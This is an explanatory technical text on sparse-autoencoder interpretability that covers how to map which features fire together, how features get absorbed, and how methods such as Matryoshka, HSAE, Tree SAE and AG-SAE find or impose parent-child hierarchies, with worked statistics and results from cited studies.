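For a feature in a large dictionary, TWERA is the most practical way to find the usual positive connections. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it to rank the features that a given feature influences. To find inhibition, a researcher can start with the largest negative virtual weights, suppress each source feature on prompts where it is active, and check whether the target becomes active. Finding connections through attention still requires attribution graphs from many prompts.

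| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Explain one activation | Edges in that prompt's attribution graph |
| Find a feature's usual positive connections | TWERA, with the virtual weight and text sample stated |
| Estimate a connection's total contribution across a body of text | ERA |
| Describe features within one narrow subject | Virtual weights among features active on that subject |
| Find candidates for inhibition | Large negative virtual weights, followed by an intervention |
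| Decide whether a particular weight is interference | Change in loss when the weight is removed |

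## Mapping which features are active together

Co-activation is one of the two factors in TWERA, but researchers can also study it alone by recording which features are active on a large sample of text. They can then compare any two features, including two from the same layer, which have no virtual weight between them. The resulting co-activation map shows which features are usually active together and what clusters they form.

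### How to make the map

Making a map takes five steps:

1. Choose a unit of text, such as a token, a passage or a whole document.
2. Set a threshold above which a feature counts as firing.
3. For every pair of features, count the units in which both fire.
4. Convert each count into a similarity score that allows for how often each feature fires overall.
5. Group features with high scores into clusters.

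The choice of unit, such as a token or a passage, can reverse the result. For example, if feature x fires only on "(" and feature z only on the words after it, they are never active on the same token but are nearly always active in the same passage. Longer units can therefore reveal relations that depend on attention moving information between positions, but they also link features that have only a topic in common.

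Longer units also make common features seem to occur with almost every other feature. If a feature fired on a random 1% of tokens, it would fire at least once in about 92% of 256-token passages (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Real firings tend to come in clumps, which lowers this share but doesn't remove the problem.

A threshold of zero counts even the weakest, least specific activations. A higher threshold removes them, but it may also remove features whose activations are always small.

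### Phi, Jaccard and conditional probability

Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 tokens, feature A fires on 200, feature B on 150, and both on 120. If they fired independently, we would expect only 200 × 150 / 10,000 = 3 joint firings. Let n₁₁ = 120 be the number of tokens on which both fire, n₁₀ = 80 the number on which only A fires, n₀₁ = 30 the number on which only B fires, and n₀₀ = 9,770 the number on which neither fires.

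The conditional probabilities are the share of A's firings that include B, and the share of B's that include A:

P(B | A) = 120 / 200 = 0.6

P(A | B) = 120 / 150 = 0.8

Jaccard similarity here compares the sets of tokens on which the two features fire:

J = n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) = 120 / 230 ≈ 0.52

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the feature fires:

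φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(200 × 9,800 × 150 × 9,850) ≈ 0.69

The four numbers under the root are the counts of tokens on which A fires, A doesn't fire, B fires, and B doesn't fire. For rare features that often fire together, phi is close to the geometric mean of the two conditional probabilities, here √(0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69. A cutoff of 0.6 would keep this pair under phi but drop it under Jaccard, so a description has to include both the measure and the cutoff.

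The measures differ more on other pairs. In this table, feature C fires on 9,000 of the 10,000 tokens, and feature D is as rare as B but never fires with A.

| Pair | Joint firings | Phi | Jaccard | P(other given A) | P(A given other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 120 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 180 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| A and D | 0 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

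C fires on 90% of A's tokens, but it also fires on 90% of all tokens, so knowing that C fired doesn't help predict whether A did. Phi is correctly zero for this pair. None of the measures gives good evidence that A and D exclude each other, because they would fire together only about three times by chance. A researcher needs much more text to establish that two rare features exclude each other.

Conditional probability is the only one of these measures with a direction. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) used it to compare features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 over ten million tokens. The paper calls the probability that the later feature fires given the earlier one "sufficiency", and the reverse "necessity". A large difference between the two probabilities can suggest that one feature is broader than the other.

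### A map of a whole dictionary

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) made an early large map in *The Geometry of Concepts*, first released in October 2024. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer-12 SAE fired in each 256-token passage. They counted a feature as firing if its activation exceeded 1. They then grouped the features using spectral clustering, which treats similarity scores as links and divides the features so that few strong links cross between groups.

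With two clusters, one was mostly active on code and math and the other on English text. With three clusters, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The researchers identified these subjects by checking which cluster had the largest share of its features active on each type of document.

They tried five similarity measures, and the code and math cluster appeared with all of them. One was the simple matching coefficient, which treats two features as agreeing on a unit when neither fires as well as when both do. It would give A and D a score of 0.965 even though they never fire together. The cluster appeared even with this measure, which suggests that the pattern is very strong.

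Li and colleagues also tested whether features that fire together have similar directions. They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and measured how much the two clusterings had in common. They then trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-activation cluster from its decoder vector. The first result exceeded that for random clusters by 954 standard deviations, and the second exceeded that for random directions by 74. Phi gave the best agreement of the five measures.

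These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the agreement is, because with 16,000 features even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from random. Features with similar directions were also less likely to fire together in layer 0 than in layer 12. A description should therefore record direction and co-activation separately.

Dividing a dictionary of 16,000 features into three clusters puts an average of more than 5,000 features in each. Knowing a feature's cluster narrows down the kind of document in which it is active, but researchers need smaller groups to learn much about the feature itself.

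### Families, subspaces and modules

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in SAEs trained on text embeddings, which represent a whole text as a single vector. The texts were the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers, so two features fire together if both are active on the same abstract. They divided co-occurrence counts by how often the features fire and linked pairs for which the result was above 0.1. This produced "feature families", each with a frequent parent feature for a broad concept and several rarer child features for narrower ones.

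If the features are sorted by family, most co-activation should fall in blocks along the diagonal of the table of pairs. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, a workshop version of the work, reports this pattern. Two child features may be related only through their parent, so a researcher who looks only for features that fire with one of them could miss its siblings.

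The features in other groups seem to cover different parts of a single subject. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke describes clusters in GPT-2 whose features jointly represent a token's position in a web address, and another cluster that covers the days of the week. These clusters were smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries, so which features are active together depends partly on dictionary size.

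Clarke's summaries differ on whether the members of a cluster make sense individually. The project page reports that they largely do, but the abstract of the talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) reports that they do in only some clusters. If a feature makes sense only as part of its group, its description has to include the group.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features across layers and tested the groups by intervention. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ended with phrases such as "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they kept the five most active features at every token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, and dropped any feature that fires on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each connected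 group of the remaining features was a module.

When the researchers removed the China module, the model named other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. When they also amplified the Nigeria module, it answered as if the question were about Nigeria. Replacing one country with another this way worked in 96% of cases, compared with 83% when they used only the most influential feature for each country. Replacing verbs worked in 48% of cases.

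The correlations alone would be weak evidence that the features in a module belong together. If two features are both active only on the word "China" in a short prompt, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent. The interventions give better evidence, although the researchers chose the modules by hand, partly by looking at the modules' effects.

The modules also grouped features with unhelpful labels. For example, no feature label in the modules from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. So the features that are active with a given feature can sometimes reveal a role that its label misses.

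### Comparing the words around each feature

A different approach is to compare the words that surround each feature when it is active. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) did this for 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2. For each feature, the paper found the 30 tokens that most often appeared near its strong activations, and linked tokens that appeared near each other at least three times. Each feature thus had its own graph, with links between tokens rather than between features.

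They compared these graphs with a graph kernel, a method that scores the similarity of two graphs. Their kernel labels each token by how often it occurs with the others, then repeatedly averages each label with those of the token's neighbors. Two features count as similar if their graphs end up with similar distributions of labels, even if the graphs share no tokens.

To evaluate the method, the researchers sorted the features into ten clusters and labeled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly letters, symbols or digits. Purity is the share of features that have the most common label in their cluster.

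| Basis of the clusters | Overall purity | Purity of clusters consisting mostly of letter features |
|---|---|---|
| Graph kernel | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder direction | 0.754 | No such cluster |
| Counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Simply counting the nearby tokens did best in two comparisons. In the second, its purity was 0.853, compared with 0.839 for the Jaccard similarity of two features' token lists, 0.769 for cosine similarity between tables of token co-occurrences, and 0.757 for the graph kernel.

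The kernel's overall score is even less impressive than it looks. Clustering by direction apparently produced only clusters in which symbols were the most common label, so 0.754 is the score a method would get by labeling every feature a symbol feature. The test favors the simpler methods, because the labels come from the same tokens those methods count, but it still gives little reason to use the graph kernel to describe a feature. The study also used only about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, so the results might differ on natural text.

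### Why features fire together

Features that are active together rarely influence each other directly. An ordinary SAE computes all its features from the same vector at once, so one feature can't activate another on the same token. Two features fire together because the vector contains both directions, which may have a common cause or just tend to occur in the same texts. A feature in one layer can influence a feature in a later layer, but co-activation doesn't distinguish this from a common cause.

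Some co-activation is also indirect. If A and B each tend to fire with C, they will often fire together even if they have no other connection. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, addressed this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each combination of active features a probability:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

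Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 if it isn't, and hᵢ reflects how often the feature fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is the tendency of features i and j to fire together after accounting for all the other features in the model. If feature C fully explains why features A and B fire together, the coupling between A and B is zero. In an artificial dataset with known groups of features, the couplings recovered the groups. But the method can account only for causes that are included as features in the model.

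Features can fire together because they share a topic, even if they do different things. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) mapped features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. The map's 141 clusters across 18 layers covered at least 96% of the features that ever fired. The clusters had clear biological themes, but the features contained little information about how genes regulate one another.

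Conversely, features with the same function may never fire together. In the bracket example, the separate features for "(" in prose and in code both switch on feature 77, but neither is a companion of the other. The same can happen when several features divide up a continuous range. Bhalla and colleagues describe features that each cover a different part of one concept, so when one is active, its neighbors tend not to be. Their method therefore looks for strong negative couplings as well as positive ones.

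Very common features often come in opposite pairs. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examined features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Most had a partner that pointed in the opposite direction and never fired at the same time. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), each pair effectively represents a single direction. A list of the features that fire together with a given feature would omit its partner, which may be the feature most closely related to it.

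The dictionary's training also affects which features appear active together. In a toy experiment in *A is for Absorption* (2024), one true feature fired only when a second, broader one did, but the SAE learned to turn the broader feature off whenever the narrower one fired. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that selects features one at a time, each accounting for some of what the previous ones missed. Unlike a standard SAE, it can easily contain features with very similar directions, as long as they don't fire on the same input.

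### Features that always fire together

If two concepts always occur together, an SAE may not be able to separate them. Suppose the model adds direction u for one and direction v for the other, always in equal amounts. The activations then contain only multiples of u + v. One feature with that direction reconstructs them just as well as two features would, and the penalty on activations favors using one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no method trained only to reconstruct activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

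Separation can fail even when features overlap only partially. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a threshold for how often features can occur together for its training method to recover all of them.

Even if a dictionary does contain two features that always fire together, the map can't distinguish them, because any other feature fires equally often with each of them. They might still have different effects on later features, which a researcher could find from their virtual weights or by steering each one separately.

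### When one adjective changes the companions

A list of the features active alongside a given feature is most useful if it stays much the same when the text changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this stability by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the features active on "shovel" to remain active in "yellow shovel", along with some features for "yellow".

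The researchers built 200 sequences of phrases, each with a noun and up to five adjectives, and put them in sentences such as "This is a yellow shovel." They compared only the features active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that were active on the noun alone. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and often with depth. In an artificial test with known features, wide enough SAEs kept nearly all the expected features, so the loss isn't inevitable.

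Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason for the losses, because SAEs designed to reduce it lost features at broadly similar rates. The researchers also argue that interference between directions is unlikely to explain losses this large. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been detectable in an earlier layer. On the noun, around 80% of these features had an input close to zero, and only a few had a strongly negative one. Most had therefore faded out rather than been suppressed.

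Sets of active features also matched human concepts no better than the model's raw activations did. Bolik and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets for different words. This overlap was no better than cosine similarity at sorting words into categories such as "bird", and was essentially unrelated to people's judgments of how typical each member is. The sets do contain some information about meaning, since grouping natural text by overlap produced coherent topics, such as political conferences.

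The adjective test covers only one kind of change, and some of the loss may be appropriate if the model represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. The test also measures how the set of active features changes on particular phrases, not how often two features fire together across a large sample. That frequency could be stable even if the individual sets are not.

Researchers shouldn't describe a feature by what happened to be active alongside it on one prompt. "B fires on 60% of the tokens where A does" is a safer description than "A occurs with B", provided they also state the text sample, the unit counted and the activation threshold. They can also repeat the measurement on reworded text and keep only the co-active features that recur. When looking for a feature that fits the description, they should accept one that lacks some of these co-active features, much as Lewis allowed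 a term to name whatever came nearest to fitting its theory.

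## Placing a feature among broader and narrower features

An unlabeled feature is easier to place if it has a broader parent feature with a clear label, because that label indicates roughly what kind of input the child responds to. But a dictionary's training also shapes its families of parent and child features, so a researcher has to work out how much of a family comes from the model itself.

### Tracing a family across dictionary sizes

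One way to find a family is to train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer and look for broad features that split in the larger ones. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, did this with eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. To compare two dictionaries, they calculated the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of each feature in the larger one and each feature in the smaller one. When the similarity exceeded 0.7, they counted the feature in the larger dictionary as a child of the feature in the smaller one.

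In the comments below their post, they describe a weekday feature in the smallest dictionary that splits into features for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 features. The weekday feature's direction seemed close to the average of the day features' directions, as one would expect if a single feature had to represent all the days.

Researchers can also run both dictionaries on the same text and compare how often each feature fires when the other does. Suppose a weekday feature fires on 700 tokens, a Monday feature fires on 100, and they fire together on 98. The weekday feature fires on 98% of the Monday feature's tokens, but the Monday feature fires on only 14% of the weekday feature's, so the weekday feature is broader. Cosine similarity can't show which feature is broader, but it takes much less computation. Bussmann and Leask found that, for similar features, it correlated highly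 with a measure based on firing.

A reader of the post suggested also checking how often the narrower features fire together, to learn how they relate to one another. If they rarely do, they are probably alternatives, like the days of the week. If they often do, they may jointly represent a range, as mixtures of red, green and blue represent colors.

Researchers can also detect a split within a single dictionary if they already know what concept to look for. *A is for Absorption* found two features in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for tokens that start with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize these tokens using the single best feature, then the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature raised the classifier's score by about 0.08, and each further feature raised it by less than 0.01. They treated any rise above 0.03 as a sign of splitting.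 They don't consider this kind of split a problem, since both features are easy to identify. A description can treat the pair as one feature, much like a supernode.

### Separating new features from refined ones

A larger dictionary also contains features for things that the smaller one missed. Bussmann and Leask separated these from refinements by stitching, which means adding a feature from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplied missing information. If it rises, the smaller dictionary probably represented that information already, so the reconstruction now includes it twice.

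They added each of the 1,536 features in one dictionary to the 768-feature dictionary, one at a time:

| Highest cosine with a feature in the smaller dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbor in the smaller dictionary is a feature for words such as "suggest" and "note", but the cosine similarity between them is only 0.352. When the novel feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.589 higher than usual, compared with 0.293 higher for the larger dictionary. Adding all 657 novel features at once reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%.

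Cosine similarity identified new features well but was less reliable for identifying features that were only refinements. About a third of the features above the cutoff still reduced the error, so they may combine a refinement with something new.

Refined features work better as replacements than as additions. Bussmann and Leask linked each refined feature to its parents, then replaced those parents in the smaller dictionary with the whole group of children. A description could use these linked groups as feature families. But the groups depend on the cutoff for linking features, which they call somewhat arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which develops the method further, uses 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

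### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

Some features in a larger dictionary are close to several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine concepts instead of dividing one. The paper explains this with an example of three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the same square with only one. Training favors having fewer features active at once, so it favors the nine combinations even though the six features are more basic.

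To find the parts of such features, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It approximates each decoder vector dᵢ as a sum of a few directions mⱼ from its own, smaller dictionary:

dᵢ ≈ Σ gᵢⱼ mⱼ

Most of the weights gᵢⱼ are zero, and the researchers aimed for about four nonzero weights per feature. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features from smaller SAEs, so features in a larger dictionary can often be described as combinations of features in a smaller one.

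A cosine cutoff can miss such combinations. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the "blue square" feature has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each, so it narrowly passes a cutoff of 0.7 and counts as a child of both. A feature with three such parts has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary contained all three.

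A feature's direction can also contain components that aren't broader features. For example, an "Einstein" feature's direction may contain "scientist" and "Germany" components, but only "scientist" is a category that Einstein belongs to. A description should therefore report "Germany" as a component of the direction, and call the feature narrower than another only if their firings support it.

### Absorption in the first-letter experiments

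Parent and child features in the same dictionary are harder to match, because a child may have absorbed some of its parent's cases. *A is for Absorption* studied this using the first letters of tokens, because the correct answer is known for every token. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, and looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe.

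In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S tokens it fires on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and a probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

Feature 1085 had taken over part of the broader feature's function. Its decoder vector had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

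To confirm this, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set each feature to zero in turn. Removing feature 1085 reduced the score of "S" relative to the other letters by more than 6. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

The absorption rate measures how often this happens. It is the fraction of tokens correctly classified by the probe for which none of the letter's main features fire and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the answer. That other feature must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction.

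Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the parent still fires weakly. The rate also can't be measured beyond layer 17, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another position.

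*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of SAE size. On an absorption benchmark where 1 is the best score, ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.988 with 2,048 features and 0.844 with 16,384.

### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", with both vectors perpendicular and of length 1. The model's activation on "short" is p + c, because every "short" token also starts with S. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

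| | Separate features | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's encoder vector | p | p − c |
| Parent's decoder vector | p | p |
| Child's encoder vector | c | c |
| Child's decoder vector | c | c + p |
| Parent's activation on p + c | 1 | 0 |
| Child's activation on p + c | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction | p + c | p + c |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total activation is 2 with separate features and 1 with absorption. Training penalizes total activation, so it favors absorption. Many SAEs fix decoder vectors at length 1, in which case the child's activation would have to be √2 ≈ 1.41, which is still less than 2.

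*A is for Absorption* proves the same for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. The average penalty from the two features is

P(parent and child) · (2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

In the paper's toy model, the parent concept is present in 25% of examples and the child in 5%, always together with the parent. Full absorption therefore lowers the penalty from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25. In a similar experiment, SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalizing total activation showed the same pattern, because absorption lets another feature be active within the limit.

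The parent feature doesn't always switch off completely. When the strength of the parent concept varied, the parent feature fired at 0.22 for a strength of 1.00, at 0.12 for 0.90, and not at all for 0.75. It can also weaken when the concepts don't form a perfect hierarchy. If the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature fired at 0.67 when both were present and at 1.00 when the parent was present alone.

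Absorption can also distort a feature's other relations. With full absorption, the parent reads p − c, so any earlier feature that writes c has a negative virtual weight to the parent. Someone reading the weights could conclude that evidence for the word "short" is evidence against the word starting with S. The negative weight does keep the parent off, but it reflects how the dictionary divides words starting with S between two features.

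### Listing a parent's exceptions

A description of a family therefore has to list the parent's exceptions. "Feature 6510 fires on tokens that start with S" is false for "short". It is more accurate to say that feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but on "short", feature 1085 fires instead and adds the same direction. The child's description should also mention this substitution, because the top examples of feature 1085 would suggest only that it detects a word, not that the model relies on it for information about the word's first letter.

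In Lewis's terms, no feature in this dictionary exactly fits the role "fires on every token that starts with S", though feature 6510 may come nearest. Adding the exceptions makes the description fit exactly, but the exceptions are partly accidents of this dictionary. They belong in a separate list, so that a researcher looking for the same feature elsewhere can leave them out.

Nobody has a list of the cases on which an unnamed feature ought to fire. *A is for Absorption* suggests looking for the asymmetry in the table above, where the child's decoder vector contains some of the parent's direction and the parent's encoder vector points partly away from the child's. The paper warns that this asymmetry can have other causes. One can also look for the feature's counterpart in a smaller dictionary, where absorption tends to be rarer. Tokens on which only the counterpart fires may be exceptions.

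### Activation coverage and its false parents

Most methods for finding parents rely on activation coverage, which requires the parent to fire whenever the child does:

coverage = tokens on which both fire / tokens on which the child fires

Coverage is the probability that the parent feature fires given that the child feature fires. Researchers accept a parent-child pair if its coverage exceeds a threshold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.9 and gave more weight to examples where the child fired strongly.

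Absorption makes coverage miss true parents. If "starts with S" never fires on "short", its coverage of the "short" feature is close to zero.

Coverage also produces false parents because it doesn't account for how often the parent fires overall. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature that fires on 96% of all tokens would count as a parent of almost any feature in the dictionary. To avoid this, Grandien and colleagues removed any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, since such features were often noisy and always active.

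Comparing the coverage with the parent's overall firing rate would also reveal this case, because both would be about 96% for an unrelated child. It wouldn't reveal the problem with a GPT-2 feature described in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026). That feature fires on 20% of tokens, so its coverage by chance would be about 20%, but it had perfect coverage of ten narrower features. It had no clear meaning of its own, and its direction was close to the main axis along which the model's activations vary.

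Another problem is that coverage counts even the weakest firing. Cao and colleagues describe a parent feature for words about time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Coverage correctly identified two narrower time features as its children, but it also picked out a feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature fired weakly on those words.

### Adding a test of meaning

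To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues added a reconstruction condition, under which the parent and the child must both help to rebuild the child's concept. They train a linear probe to distinguish tokens on which the child fires from all others, and treat the probe's direction d* as the true direction of the concept. The score is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two decoder vectors. Taking the smaller number means that a high score requires both features to point toward the concept. In an invented example, a Monday feature with a value of 0.7 and a time feature with 0.4 would score 0.4. The political feature might have a value of 0.8, but if the time feature had only 0.02 for the political concept, the pair would score 0.02.

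The probe is necessary because the child's encoder vector can't serve as the true direction. Training makes that vector nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder vector, even in a genuine parent-child pair. But since the probe is trained on the child's firings, it can show only whether the parent contributes to what the child detects, not whether the child detects a sensible concept.

The reconstruction condition alone isn't enough to identify a parent feature. A feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the Monday probe better than the time feature did, but of the two, only the time feature is a broader concept that covers Monday. A parent has to be broad enough to fire whenever the child does and specific enough to share its meaning.

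### Hierarchies imposed by training

Researchers have also trained dictionaries to form hierarchies, so it is important to ask whether the training revealed a given link or created it.

Matryoshka SAEs, from 2025, contain a small dictionary within a larger one, often with several more levels. Each level has to reconstruct the input without the features added later. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary has to represent the word "short" without the "short" feature, so the broad feature has to fire. This reduces absorption. Training imposes the levels but not which features are parents of which, so researchers look for those links afterwards.

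The 2025 SAE that selects features one at a time uses matching pursuit, which imposes no levels or links. After it subtracts a parent's contribution, the remainder has no component along the parent's direction, so the next feature it selects tends to add something different. The SAE recovered a known hierarchy in an artificial dataset, but on GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary SAE.

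The hierarchical SAE (HSAE) of Luo and colleagues trains four dictionaries together, with 2,048 to 16,384 features. Every 5,000 training steps, each feature outside the smallest dictionary takes as its parent the most similar feature in the next smaller one. An extra loss then pulls each parent's output toward the sum of its children's outputs:

loss for a parent = ‖parent's output − sum of its children's outputs‖²

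Training also occasionally replaces a parent with its children when reconstructing the input. One of the resulting trees has a feature for science and technology at the top, one for scientific disciplines below it, and then separate features for words such as "science" and for names such as "biology". The method first picks links by similarity, and training then strengthens them. Every feature gets a parent except the 20% with the weakest matches, a share that Luo and colleagues chose in advance. A child can still fire when its parent doesn't. With 16,384 features, the HSAE scored 0.922 on the absorption benchmark, compared with 0.844 for the ordinary SAE.

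Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues built in May 2026, has a stricter rule that sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. This rule guarantees perfect coverage, so perfect coverage is no evidence that the model itself organizes the two concepts this way. Tree SAE assigns children to parents during training, mainly by giving unused features to parents with a large reconstruction error. Each level also has to reconstruct the input together with the levels above it, which encourages links to meet the reconstruction condition. Tree SAE produced more pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs, but some of its links failed the reconstruction condition, and it had many dead features.

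### Features with several parents

In a tree, each child has only one parent, but "blue square" should have two. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, published in September, allow a feature to have no parent, one or several. Their method, the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE), evaluates a whole set of parents at once and requires that:

- all the parents usually fire when the child does;
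- their combined output comes close to the child's output, and closer than that of any smaller or alternative set;
- the child still improves the reconstruction when all its parents are active, so it isn't a mere copy of them.

The most closely examined case is a Gemma-2-2B feature for "appellant" in court documents. This child feature has three parents, which fire on phrases about appeals courts, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and on words for the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired. The child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was active. The score for how well the parents matched the child's output was 0.55 for all three, 0.45 for the best pair and 0.25 for the best single parent.

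Together, the three parents nearly define when this feature fires. An unnamed feature with such parents would need little further description of its inputs. However, Shen and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to read, and most features had no parents. Of the 30,718 active features, 65% had neither parents nor children, 12% had only children, 18% had one parent, and 5% had several. The HSAE, by contrast, gives a parent to 80% of the features that could have one.

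AG-SAE searches a trained dictionary for links between broader and narrower features, retrains the dictionary to fit those links, and then searches again. The number of features with parents rose from 3,125 at the start to 7,091 after five rounds. Many of the final links therefore appeared only after training had begun to favor them, so the hierarchy is partly a product of the retraining.

The researchers compared several methods on Gemma-2-2B. A link passed if it held up on new text, if the child added something beyond its parents, and if a language model judged the features' labels to be related in the right way. Of the sampled links, 70% passed all three tests for AG-SAE, compared with 51% for the HSAE, 41% for links found afterwards in an ordinary SAE, 25% for a Matryoshka SAE and 19% for Tree SAE. The first two tests favor AG-SAE because they resemble the criteria it uses to choose links.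 Labels played no part in that choice, and on the label test AG-SAE's lead over the ordinary SAE was smaller for children with one parent, at 77% to 69%.

| Method | Where the links come from | Found or imposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or matching pursuit SAE | Researchers compare features after training | Found |
| Matryoshka SAE | Researchers compare features after training | Levels imposed, links found |
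| HSAE | Similarity between dictionaries, updated during training | Found, then strengthened by training |
| Tree SAE | Assignment during training, with children switched off when the parent is off | Imposed |
| AG-SAE | Tests of whole parent sets, repeated during training | Found, then strengthened by training |

### Testing hierarchies on images

Grandien and colleagues set out what a meaningful hierarchy should satisfy, whichever method produced it. They list seven requirements, each with a measurement that needs no human labels:

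| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of one parent are related | Similarity of their typical images |
| An active child has an active parent | Activation coverage |
| The parent is usually at least as active as the child | Share of joint firings in which it is |
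| An active parent often has an active child | Share of the parent's firings with at least one child |
| Parent and children strengthen together | Correlation of the parent's activation with its strongest child's |

The second measurement was correct for 94% of parent-child pairs on ImageNet, a collection of labeled images with a known hierarchy of categories.

They then tested six types of SAE on three image encoders. These included an ordinary SAE, a matching pursuit SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and a design called H-SAE, which is different from the HSAE of Luo and colleagues. H-SAE gives each of 361 broad features exactly 16 children, so it imposes its hierarchy completely. For the other five types, they built the hierarchy after training, using coverage.

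On CLIP, an image model trained with captions, about a third of the ordinary SAE's 6,144 features had a place in the hierarchy. Child features were generally more specific than their parents and resembled their siblings, so even a dictionary trained without any hierarchy contained sensible families. Nearly all of these families had just two levels. Only a Matryoshka SAE that nests different levels of sparsity, instead of different dictionary sizes, produced many deeper families. But many features in its lower levels overlapped heavily with a sibling, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

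Matching pursuit produced no hierarchy on CLIP, probably because its related features rarely fire together. H-SAE's children reliably fired with their parents, but most had no clear meaning. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no apparent connection to either. Imposing links between features evidently doesn't ensure that they have related meanings.

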